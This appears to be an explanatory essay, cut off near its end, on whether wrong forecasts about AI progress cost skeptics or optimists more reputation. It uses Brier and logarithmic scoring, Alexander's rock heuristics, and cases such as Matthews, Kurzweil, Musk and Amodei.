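# Reputational costs of wrong forecasts about AI progress: skeptics and optimists compared

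## Two kinds of wrong forecast and what each can cost

Forecasting AI progress means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. People have made such forecasts since the field began. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), reports that attendees at the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, where AI research got its name, answered a poll about future progress. Researchers, company founders, investors and columnists now regularly make forecasts in public, and many turn out wrong.

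Forecasts about AI progress can predict too little or too much. A stagnation forecast predicts that progress will stop, slow sharply or hit a limit by some time. A rapid-progress forecast predicts that AI will soon reach a stated high capability, whether the forecaster welcomes or fears it. That capability is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Failed stagnation forecasts may damage a forecaster's reputation less than failed rapid-progress forecasts do, or they may damage it more. It is also possible that accuracy hardly affects the reputation of either group.

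Skeptics and optimists have both made wrong forecasts in recent years. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, forecast large advances by AI in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Among optimists, Elon Musk answered "Next year" when asked in May 2024 how long AGI would take. By the end of 2025 he was predicting 2026 instead, Gizmodo reported in *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

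| | AI reached the level in question | AI fell short of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stagnation forecast** | Wrong (Marcus on AI and mathematics, 2025) | Right |
| **Rapid-progress forecast** | Right | Wrong (Musk on AGI by 2025) |

In the same short period, AI advanced enough to prove Marcus's remark wrong but not enough to meet Musk's date. Marcus's remark is an awkward example because he was rejecting someone else's forecast, not naming a limit of his own. A run of mathematical proofs also does not refute his wider claim that AGI is not close.

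The table also doesn't account for degree. In August 2025 Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94% by September. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters and still badly underestimated the pace of progress.

### The costs and who imposes them

Reputational cost is whatever a forecaster loses after a failed forecast. That may be perceived competence (other people's estimate of whether the forecaster knows the subject), an audience of readers and subscribers, professional standing (posts, invitations and the respect of colleagues), or money. Different people control each of these. Peers hand out posts and invitations, journalists decide whom to quote and in what tone, the public decides whether to keep reading, and investors decide whom to fund.

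A forecaster can lose standing with one group and keep the favour of another. Fortune (2024) warned readers that Musk's forecasts were "often premature". Gizmodo mocked his AGI dates, but the same article reported that he had told staff at xAI, his AI company, that it was drawing $20 billion to $30 billion in funding a year. Investors may never have considered the missed date, so the funding does not show that they forgave it.

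Critics in the same trade can differ just as much in how they treat forecasters they disagree with. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems rapidly taking over the work of improving AI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it overstates the length of real research tasks AI can handle by a factor of more than 100. But he calls its authors competent and honest, and explicitly declines to blame forecasters, who had no real-world data when they built their models. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, is much harsher. He approvingly quotes the essayist Casey Mock's verdict that the predictions of people who warn of AI catastrophe have been "nearly without exception, wrong", along with Mock's comparison of their method to fan fiction. Neither critic expects what these forecasters expect, but Naam does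 almost no harm to their reputations, while Marcus tries to do a great deal.

Audiences also look at different evidence. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, observes that people who regard AI as a normal technology, himself included, prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to bring limitless prosperity or ruin listen to people inside the industry. Even when audiences look at the same evidence, they may still disagree. The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs of slowing or acceleration, or merely to confirm what they already believed.

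Forecasters can also lose reputation just for holding a view, which is easy to mistake for losing it by being wrong. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many readers accused him of believing the hype of AI company chiefs. The accusation came years before anyone could check the forecast, so he would have faced it whether or not he was correct.

### Why the two errors are hard to compare

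The most obvious obstacle is that some forecasts have no date. A forecast of AGI by 2025 fails on a known day, but someone who forecasts that deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks, the basis of current AI) is about to "hit a wall" can always reply that the wall is a little further on. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026), himself a sceptic about imminent superintelligence, says a responsible sceptic avoids confident predictions of this kind.

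The imbalance also affects any tally of failures. Keenable's online list, *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), contains 44 missed predictions by 30 people and includes only statements whose deadlines had passed. An undated claim that AI progress will stall cannot be included, however wrong it turns out to be. The list's cluster of misses on AGI and driverless cars is therefore poor evidence of whether optimists or skeptics err more often.

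The word "optimist" can describe someone who expects fast progress or someone who expects good consequences. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of recent forecasts, the newsletter writer Zvi sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 and finds this alarming. People who expect good consequences can also fear very bad ones. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

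This matters for reputation because warnings and sales pitches draw different kinds of blame. Marcus criticizes those who fear AGI and call it imminent for more than their dates. He argues that they gave AI companies free publicity and so sped up what they wanted to slow. A forecaster in that position may lose reputation both because the forecast was wrong and because of its supposed effects, and an outside observer will struggle to separate the two.

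"Progress" is just as slippery. It may mean capability (what a system can do when tested), revenue, or adoption by firms and workers, and these have come apart:

- On revenue, Todd reports that superforecasters, people with proven records of successful prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.
- On adoption, Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, points out that the digital employees promised for 2025 did not turn up. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* adds that a new capability record will not by itself persuade firms to hand over work. Todd, who thinks most people underestimated AI, agrees that large effects on employment and economic output have yet to appear.
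- On capability, the answer depends on the test. Naam calculates that at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times the length of task that AI manages inside OpenAI, and 41 times the length inside Google.

Someone who predicted in 2024 that AI would change little by 2026 can point to the employment figures, while someone who predicted enormous advances can point to AI's progress in mathematics. Both can claim to have been right, to audiences ready to agree.

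Even when survey questions are careful, the same group of researchers can look fairly bold on one and very cautious on another. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date moved to 2116. In both cases, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. They do not know what caused the gap, though they suspect the wording had an effect.

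Forecasts of AGI are even harder to judge, because people who use the term disagree about what would count. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, putting himself "70 to 80% there". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had recently said that AGI already exists, but he was using a modest definition, an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. A forecast of AGI by 2026 has therefore come true by Huang's standard but not by Brockman's.

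### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting researchers address part of this problem with resolution, a ruling on whether a forecast event happened, based on criteria fixed beforehand. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the target of a forecast commonly needs to be well specified and open to unambiguous judgment, and they give a model example from chess. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the top human level in 1997. General machine intelligence has no agreed rating scale, which may be why so many forecasts about it have done badly.

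Where a forecast states a probability, the Brier score measures how far off it was. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all of a person's forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. Williams supplies a usable case: in a 2022 tournament a group of superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI system did so in July of that year, so the score on that question is

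(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

If no system had managed it, the same forecast would have scored about 0.0005. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way.

A single bad score does not prove that someone forecasts badly. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Forecasters who give 2.3% to each of a hundred unrelated events should expect two or three of them to occur, and only a long record can show whether many more do. This applies to both skeptics and optimists. Grace and colleagues' respondents collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and if 2027 ends without that happening, that alone will not make the forecast wrong.

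Most of the forecasts people argue about include no probability. "Next year" and "pure fantasy" both sound close to certain, but anyone who wants to calculate a Brier score for them has to make up a probability.

### AI progress in late 2026

Judging past forecasts requires knowing where AI now stands. METR's chart tracks the length of software tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. According to METR figures cited by Williams, that length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that it rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but warns that the confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours.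 In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also harder to measure. The research group Epoch AI finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). However, METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with humans still central to the work, according to OpenAI's *Research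 acceleration* (2026). Despite this progress, the AGI that Musk predicted for 2025 did not arrive, and Electrek (2026) counts that forecast as one in a series of his missed AI dates.

### What would show a real difference in cost

The Brier score ignores the direction of an error, so it can identify opposite errors of equal size. If one forecaster gives 5% to an event that happens and another gives 95% to an event that does not, both score 0.9025. If the first then keeps her column and invitations while the second loses his, the size of their errors cannot explain the difference.

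A comparison of wrong forecasts by skeptics and optimists might be able to control for visibility. The two forecasts would need similar deadlines and press coverage, and the forecasters would need similar standing at the start, since a billionaire and a junior researcher have very different amounts to lose and very different means of recovering from a mistake. Researchers would also need to measure the consequences for each audience separately, before and after the outcome became known.

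People can also suffer losses simply for holding an unpopular view, as Todd did before the outcome was known. Using all four cells of the table separates these losses from those caused by being wrong. For stagnation forecasts, the loss from being wrong is the losses of people whose forecasts failed minus the losses of people whose forecasts came true. The same subtraction works for rapid-progress forecasts, and the two results can then be compared.

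An experiment can approximate this design by showing strangers the same invented forecaster and varying only the forecast and the outcome, but it measures little beyond perceived competence. Real careers also show effects on jobs and money. But each career is a single case, forecasters differ in fame, and people dispute whether some forecasts came true, so a few skeptics or optimists who stayed prominent can't show which kind of error harms a forecaster more.

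## The case that wrong stagnation forecasts cost less

People who think skeptics get off lightly rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from several writers, it has four parts:

1. Doubt sounds rigorous and enthusiasm sounds like selling, so skeptics start with more credit.
2. In any given year "not yet" is usually the right answer, so skeptics are seldom wrong.
3. A claim that AI will "never" do something has no deadline, so nobody can name the day it failed.
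4. Skeptics tend to side with established institutions, and people forgive those who err in such company.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

### Doubt and salesmanship

The finance writer Morgan Housel has made the best-known case that doubt sounds clever. In *Why Does Pessimism Sound So Smart?*, he and Tom Gardner observe that an investor who expects prices to rise sounds like a reckless cheerleader, while one who expects a fall sounds sharp enough to have looked past the headlines. Yet by their figures the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 18,000-fold in a century. They add that people still criticize Jeremy Siegel, a Wharton finance professor, as a blind enthusiast for shares, though the market has risen 40-fold since he began recommending them on television in the early 1980s.

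Housel also says in Collab Fund's *The Seduction of Pessimism* that pessimism can be "hard to distinguish from critical thinking" and optimism hard to distinguish from salesmanship. He thinks people drop optimism at the first sign of trouble but hold on to pessimism indefinitely. After oil prices soared in 2008, many people assumed petrol would stay expensive for good. Producers found new ways to drill, prices fell, and the pessimists, in Housel's words, "went quiet". He doesn't say whether any of them lost a job or an audience.

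The philosopher John Stuart Mill made this complaint in a debating speech of May 1828, printed in his *Journals and Debating Speeches* (1963). He said that a large class of people admire as a sage "the man who despairs when others hope", and suppose that wisdom means seeing less far than everyone else.

None of this was about AI, and it applies poorly to AI forecasts. Housel's pessimist expects things to get worse, while someone who forecasts stagnation in AI mostly expects things to stay as they are. According to BusinessLIVE (2019), Housel thinks pessimism appeals partly because it requires action, whereas optimism means staying the course. He also says that anyone who warns people of danger gets their undivided attention. In both respects, his pessimist resembles someone who warns that AI will soon threaten everybody, which is a forecast of rapid progress.

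It is reasonable to suspect a company chief of selling when he forecasts great things for his own product, and that suspicion can spread to people with nothing to sell, as Todd found in 2025. But Housel and Mill offer intelligent observations, not measurements. Gardner and Housel cite research in which harsh book reviewers seemed more competent than kind ones, but later events can't prove a book review wrong the way they can a forecast.

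### "Not yet" is usually right

People who say that skeptics have it easy most often have in mind Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022). Alexander invents a security guard who ignores every noise because he assumes it is the wind, a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin, and a futurist who answers every announcement of a revolution with "No it won't". Each follows a rule of thumb that is right 99.9% of the time. Alexander argues that each is useless, because a rock with the rule painted on it would do as well.

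His story about a volcano bears most directly on reputation. A queen employs experts to warn her of an eruption, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Honest experts sometimes report that the lava looks odd. Others secretly consult a rock inscribed "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The queen punishes the honest experts for false alarms and promotes the confident ones. After five centuries, only rock-readers are left to advise her, and then the volcano erupts. At those odds, a rock-reader's chance of getting through a 40-year career without a mistake is 0.999 to the power of 40, or about 96%.

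A less extreme example shows how far a good reputation can drift from a good score. Suppose that companies announce 100 breakthroughs in a year and one is real. One forecaster, the constant doubter, gives all of them 0%. Another, the selective forecaster, gives 30% to five claims, including the real one, and 0% to the other 95. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

Constant doubter: (0 − 1)² ÷ 100 = 0.0100

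Selective forecaster: [(0.30 − 1)² + 4 × (0.30 − 0)²] ÷ 100 = (0.49 + 0.36) ÷ 100 = 0.0085

The selective forecaster did better. But an audience that misreads "30%" as "this will probably happen" will remember four false alarms from that forecaster and one miss from the doubter. Neither forecaster put any claim above 50%, so if they had to answer yes or no, both would have been wrong once, about the real breakthrough.

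The Brier score also treats the doubter gently, because no single question can add more than 1 to the total. The logarithmic score is harsher. It takes the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, finds its natural logarithm, reverses the sign and averages the results. For the real breakthrough the selective forecaster's penalty is −ln(0.30), about 1.20. The doubter's is −ln(0), which is infinite, and no number of correct answers can make up for it. Saying 1% every time instead of 0% avoids the infinite penalty but still leaves the doubter behind:

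| | Always 0% | Always 1% | 30% on five claims, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Logarithmic score | Infinite | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| Errors, if the audience hears 30% as "yes" | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The selective forecaster was lucky that the real breakthrough was not among the 95 claims given 0%. If it had been, that forecaster's logarithmic score would have been infinite too.

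Alexander says that his futurist, who doubts every claim, gets the best Brier score of all. Zvi disagrees in *Rock is Strong*, a reply to the essay, arguing that something strange eventually does happen and the futurist's Brier score then explodes. Neither is fully right. A forecaster who can tell good claims from bad does beat the futurist, as Zvi says, but under the Brier score the margin is small and nothing explodes, so his description fits the logarithmic score better.

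The selective forecaster also has to raise few false alarms to score better than the doubter. If the selective forecaster had given 30% to six false claims instead of four, the Brier score would have been 0.0103, worse than the doubter's. Zvi makes a related point about Alexander's weatherman, who always says that no hurricane is coming. If the rival forecasters can't predict hurricanes, people cancel voyages for nothing when they heed the warnings. The rivals then deserve their reputation for crying wolf, and the town is right to prefer the man who never gives a warning.

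Outside these invented cases, how often "not yet" is right depends on the claims. Luu graded the past predictions of well-known technology futurists and found Patrick Dixon's 10% accurate, yet still rated him much better than the others on big-picture predictions. Anyone who rejected every prediction from futurists like these would usually have been right. But rejecting all of Dixon's would have been wrong about one time in ten, far more often than the one in a thousand implied by Alexander's 99.9%. Zvi doubts that figure even for a columnist who debunks odd-sounding ideas. At two columns a week, it would allow her only one mistake in about ten years.

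In AI, the forecast "not yet" has been right every year about AGI, by any demanding definition, but it was wrong about the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. "Not yet" has a good record against technology forecasts in general, but a skeptic who relies on that record for AI in 2026 is assuming that AI will behave like other technologies.

### "Never" without a date

A skeptic who says "never" can be proved wrong, even though lists of failed predictions, such as Keenable's, leave out undated ones. "AI will never write a publishable proof" fails on the day AI writes one, whereas "AI will one day run a company" can't fail because there is always more time. If dates were all that mattered, an undated stagnation forecast would be riskier than an undated rapid-progress forecast.

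Vagueness about what AI will never do protects many skeptics. If someone says that AI will never really understand language, no test result forces them to concede, because they can always say that the system is only imitating understanding. Optimists can use the same defence, as Huang did with his modest definition of AGI. Vagueness would therefore favour skeptics only if they were vaguer on average, which neither Alexander nor Housel tries to show.

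### Safety with the institutions

Alexander's weatherman is eventually wrong, when a hurricane comes and many people die. He explains that nobody can predict every outlier. The town's businessmen, journalists and politicians take his side, and he gets his old job back. Alexander suggests that experts might behave like this because missing something nobody else saw is forgivable, while departing from a well-known rule and turning out wrong is humiliating. Zvi goes further, writing that when people defend the accepted view and are wrong, everyone else quietly agrees to "memory hole" the mistake, and those who do remember it say that the other side had looked ridiculous at the time.

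The weatherman is fictional, and Zvi gives no cases of careers that survived in this way. Zucker gives a real one from the early weeks of Covid in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*. On 31 January 2020, the news site Vox tweeted that the new virus would not become a deadly pandemic. A week later, its reporter Kelsey Piper stressed in an article how little anyone knew and said the toll could reach the tens of thousands. In late March, she wrote that her private judgment had been better than her public one. She had told her family in early February to plan for quarantine, but held back in print because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of health officials who were still calling the risk low.

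Zucker concludes that a person who is right about an unlikely disaster immediately loses credibility as an individual, while the harm from missing the disaster comes later and is shared by everyone. Piper's account is good evidence that a reporter expected a false alarm to hurt her reputation, but not that it would have. People who played down the threat also faced a penalty, though a mild one. Zucker opens his essay with the Vox tweet, a similar reassurance from Anthony Fauci, and headlines in which BuzzFeed and the Washington Post told readers to worry about flu instead.

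This part of the argument is also hard to reconcile with Mill. His sage is admired for despairing when others hope, which sets him apart from the crowd, whereas Alexander's weatherman is safe because he agrees with it. An AI skeptic can have both advantages only when enthusiasts are loud and institutions are unconvinced, as was roughly the case in 2015.

### Dylan Matthews changes his mind

That year the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. He knew them mainly for buying malaria nets and campaigning for better treatment of farm animals. He found them talking about the danger from advanced AI, and wrote an article for Vox arguing that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a valuable movement.

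In his 2026 essay *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. Several people he met at the conference went on to do important work in AI. Chris Olah helped found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell shaped the character of its Claude models. Matthews thinks he should have been open to the possibility that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously, though he doesn't think he should have adopted these people's exact views, which differed from one another.

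He blames two habits of thought. The first was trusting mainstream institutions. He reasoned that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. They weren't, and he now thinks these institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or less interested in it. The second was disliking anything that resembled "futurism". He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people required too many leaps of imagination.

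Both habits resemble the rules on Alexander's rocks, and Matthews has not completely abandoned them. He still considers long chains of speculation unreliable and cites the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. He remains extremely skeptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30% a year and doubts that AI will soon be running robot factories in the desert, but he would now listen to the argument.

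Matthews's figures also show how far the institutions have moved. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, which forecast very rapid progress, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews says the actual figure is on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion. With that much money behind AI, a skeptic can no longer count on the establishment's agreement, and someone who forecasts stagnation today may not have whatever protection Matthews had in 2015.

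Some readers replied that Matthews had conceded too much. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, accepts that Matthews misjudged the technology but denies that the people who judged it correctly did good by acting on it. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Others in the movement worked out that larger models improve predictably, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. henryaj contrasts them with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb and at first tried to keep the idea quiet. But henryaj admits that AI might have developed in much the same way without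 them. Another reader doubted that safety researchers had reduced the danger at all, since companies had commercial reasons to do much of the same work.

These replies show that even people who correctly forecast rapid progress can lose respect because of what they did with their forecasts. If this is common, some of the respect optimists lose after a failed forecast is not a penalty for being wrong, and the gap between their penalty and the skeptics' is smaller than it looks.

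Matthews seems to have suffered little for being wrong, though he did suffer for writing the article. Most of the effective altruists he knew thought it was very bad, and he says the conference stopped letting journalists report freely because of what he had done. He found the conflict painful and gives his dislike of conflict as one reason he left journalism. But all of that criticism came in or soon after 2015, when nobody could yet know how AI would turn out, so it was a reaction to his view rather than to a failed forecast. He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which was already concerned about AI when he profiled it as a journalist. It hired him even though he had dismissed the subject in print.

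Matthews's career is only one case, and an imperfect test. His 2015 article was not strictly a stagnation forecast, because it questioned a movement's priorities and set no limit on what AI would achieve by any date. He also made his admission to readers who had good reason to welcome it, since it proved them right. One longtime skeptic who replied to him admitted not wanting "to take the ego hit" of doing the same. A columnist who had built an audience on doubting AI would risk more by telling those readers they had been misled, and Matthews's experience doesn't show how they would react.

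## The case that wrong rapid-progress forecasts cost less

Other people think skeptics have it worse. They argue that a bold forecast brings attention, money and influence, and that a forecaster who misses a date simply names a later one. Skeptics who doubted the forecast from the start, in this view, get little credit and a good deal of ridicule. Gary Marcus has charged that people who called AGI imminent gave AI companies free publicity, which fits this view because publicity arrives long before anyone can check the forecast.

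### Who gets a hearing

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that people who expect AI to transform everything, whom he calls "maximalists", have won the news cycle but refuse to admit it. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson host podcasts and enjoy debate, but deBoer says neither had invited an AI skeptic. He says the presenters of *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast, regularly interview people with a financial stake in AI. He also claims that the newspaper's magazine devoted a special issue to AI without printing any real skepticism.

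deBoer describes anger as well. In a long footnote he sketches a future in which language models disappoint: revenue lags behind investment, companies find the models too unreliable for important work, and share prices fall. He offers this as plausible, not certain, and thinks it shouldn't offend anyone. Yet he finds that many people online, and some established writers, treat a pessimistic forecast about AI as an offence in itself.

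He doesn't count guests, so his examples can't show how often podcasts invite skeptics. The anger he describes also came before anyone could know whether the skeptics were wrong. Todd met similar hostility from the opposite side when he argued that AGI might come by 2030. Evidence of what happens after a forecast fails has to come from people whose predicted dates have passed.

### Musk, Hinton and the moving date

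According to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a late-2025 essay by a critic of forecasts of imminent AGI, Elon Musk had predicted every year since about 2018 that Teslas would drive themselves, or come close to it, within about a year. He had missed the date and moved it back a year about seven times. His AGI forecast has also moved back a year, from 2025 to 2026.

The critic objects to repeating the same mistake, not to changing a date, and admits that the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening each year. If that probability is right and the years are independent, the chance of seven misses in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the misses are little evidence against the forecasts. If the forecaster says 80% each year, the chance is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. The essay reports no probabilities from Musk, but "next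 year" sounds much closer to 80% than to 10%.

Journalists have attached warnings to Musk's predicted dates and sometimes mocked them, which has hurt his reputation a little. But he was still running Tesla after all seven misses, and xAI was still raising money.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award, has avoided the problem by giving a wide range. According to the same essay, he said in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, stressed his low confidence, and repeated the estimate in 2024 and 2025. That would move his range from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045, though the critic concedes that this reads him too literally. His forecast can't be proved wrong for many years, so some rapid-progress forecasts are as hard to prove wrong as a claim that AI will "hit a wall" one day.

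### Ray Kurzweil's 86%

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 86% of them correct, counting 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct". He rated 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

Kurzweil graded some of his own predictions generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. In judging his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. When a technology was still a few years away, he called the prediction essentially correct because his predictions were for decades, not single years.

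In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the same book into 172 predictions, a finer division than Kurzweil's own, and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Both groups of volunteers marked more predictions false than true. Armstrong still considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, because specific predictions seldom come true by chance, but he thought Kurzweil was a very poor judge of his own record. Luu was harsher in 2022 and found only 4 of 59 predictions correct.

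| Who graded | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% (and 12% partly correct) |
| Armstrong's first group | 172 from the same book | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong's second group | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Luu | 59 from a Wikipedia list | 7% | 93% |

The top and bottom rows cover different sets of predictions. For the 7% figure, Luu graded a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis cited when he repeated the 86% claim. The list includes predictions from other books, with deadlines from 1985 to 2019, so Luu was not quite right when he wrote in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) that 7% was Kurzweil's true accuracy on the exact predictions behind the 86% claim. Luu also counts near misses as misses. Kurzweil defended his forecast of telephones that translate speech by pointing to translation apps on sale in December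 2009. Luu marked a similar prediction wrong because, in his view, the technology was basically hopeless in 2010 and still worked poorly in 2022.

Even so, no outside grader came near 86%, and people kept citing the figure. Kurzweil repeated it in an interview with Fortune (2017), four years after Armstrong published his results. He added that 78% of the predictions had been correct "exactly to the year", although in 2010 he had asked critics to judge them by the decade. When the interviewer asked for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009. Luu says people were still citing the 86% in 2026, and thinks this is because hardly anyone looks at the details.

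Kurzweil's reputation for accuracy was also worth money. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that his ventures depended on the credibility of his forecasts. It reports that Singularity University, which he founded with Diamandis, charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training.

Like Musk, Kurzweil has pushed back his predicted dates. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this to happen by 2029. Over those 15 years, the predicted date moved back 18 years.

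It is reasonable to be lenient with someone who foresees a surprising technology but gets the date wrong by a few years, because the forecast still told people something useful. One reader of Armstrong's results remarked in 2020 that several of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, such as the everyday use of translation apps, had come true only in the previous few years. The reader doubted that anyone extrapolating from the technology of 1999 would have made them. Luu replies to this kind of defence that the predictions Kurzweil got right on the Wikipedia list were mostly dull ones, such as that no giant economic collapse would stop growth. If Luu is right, audiences who forgive Kurzweil's misses because he is bold are crediting him for bold forecasts that failed.

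### Amodei and 90% of code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in mid-March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code by mid-September, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*. The critic says nothing close to this happened. Amodei answered that the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When pressed, he said it held "on many teams, not uniformly, everywhere".

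The score depends on whose code counts:

- If the forecast covered all code, it failed by the critic's account, though the critic gives no figure for the share that AI was writing.
- If it covered Anthropic and some of its partners, Amodei at first said that it had come true.
- If it covered many teams at those companies, Amodei stood by it, but outsiders had no way to check.

The critic sees the narrower versions as a way to avoid admitting error. The original forecast, as the essay reports it, was about code in general, so it is fairest to count it as wrong. But AI's ability to program did improve quickly. Luu, who says he has no particular financial interest in AI companies, describes a 2026 project in which he had AI build a new text-matching engine and use it to speed up a search tool. The project took minutes of human time, and he estimates that before language models it would probably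 have cost more than a million dollars. One programmer's experience can't establish what share of code AI writes, but it suggests that Amodei was right about the direction and wrong about the date or the scope.

Anthropic's wrong forecast doesn't seem to have hurt its business, since its and OpenAI's combined revenue later beat forecasts. Customers can judge a coding tool by using it, so they have little reason to care whether its maker once got the timing of a prediction wrong.

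### Why famous forecasters are a poor test

All four men had standing apart from their forecasts. Musk and Amodei ran large companies, Hinton had his research, and Kurzweil had a career as an inventor. A junior researcher or freelance writer who said every year that AGI was a year away would not have that protection. The four men's examples show that a wrong rapid-progress forecast need not end a career, but not how much one would harm an ordinary person.

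Luu's review of futurists has a similar limitation. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one of them had a poor record. The physicist Michio Kaku, for example, scored 3%, yet he has had a nationally syndicated radio show since 2006 and often appears on television. But a futurist who lost his audience after a few bad forecasts would be unlikely to be on such a list. Anyone who looks only at people who remained famous will conclude that wrong forecasts do little harm to a reputation.

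Musk and Kurzweil may also owe their resilience more to confidence than to optimism. Luu quotes the writer Michał Zalewski, who argues that the surest way to win a following is to take strong positions that leave no room for doubt. Zalewski's example is Ed Zitron, a critic who says AI is a scam. Luu thinks Zitron's admirers defend his failed forecasts the same way Kurzweil's admirers defend Kurzweil's.

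He finds the same persistence in the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Ehrlich later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and in 2015 he said that his language would be even more apocalyptic if he were writing then. Ehrlich kept a public platform for half a century while forecasting catastrophe. If confidence protects a forecaster's reputation, cautious forecasters on both sides will lose more credibility for their mistakes than confident ones.

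### Ordinary forecasters on Wall Street

Evidence about less famous people comes from finance. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) examines how security analysts' forecasts of company profits affected their careers. Its data cover 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000.

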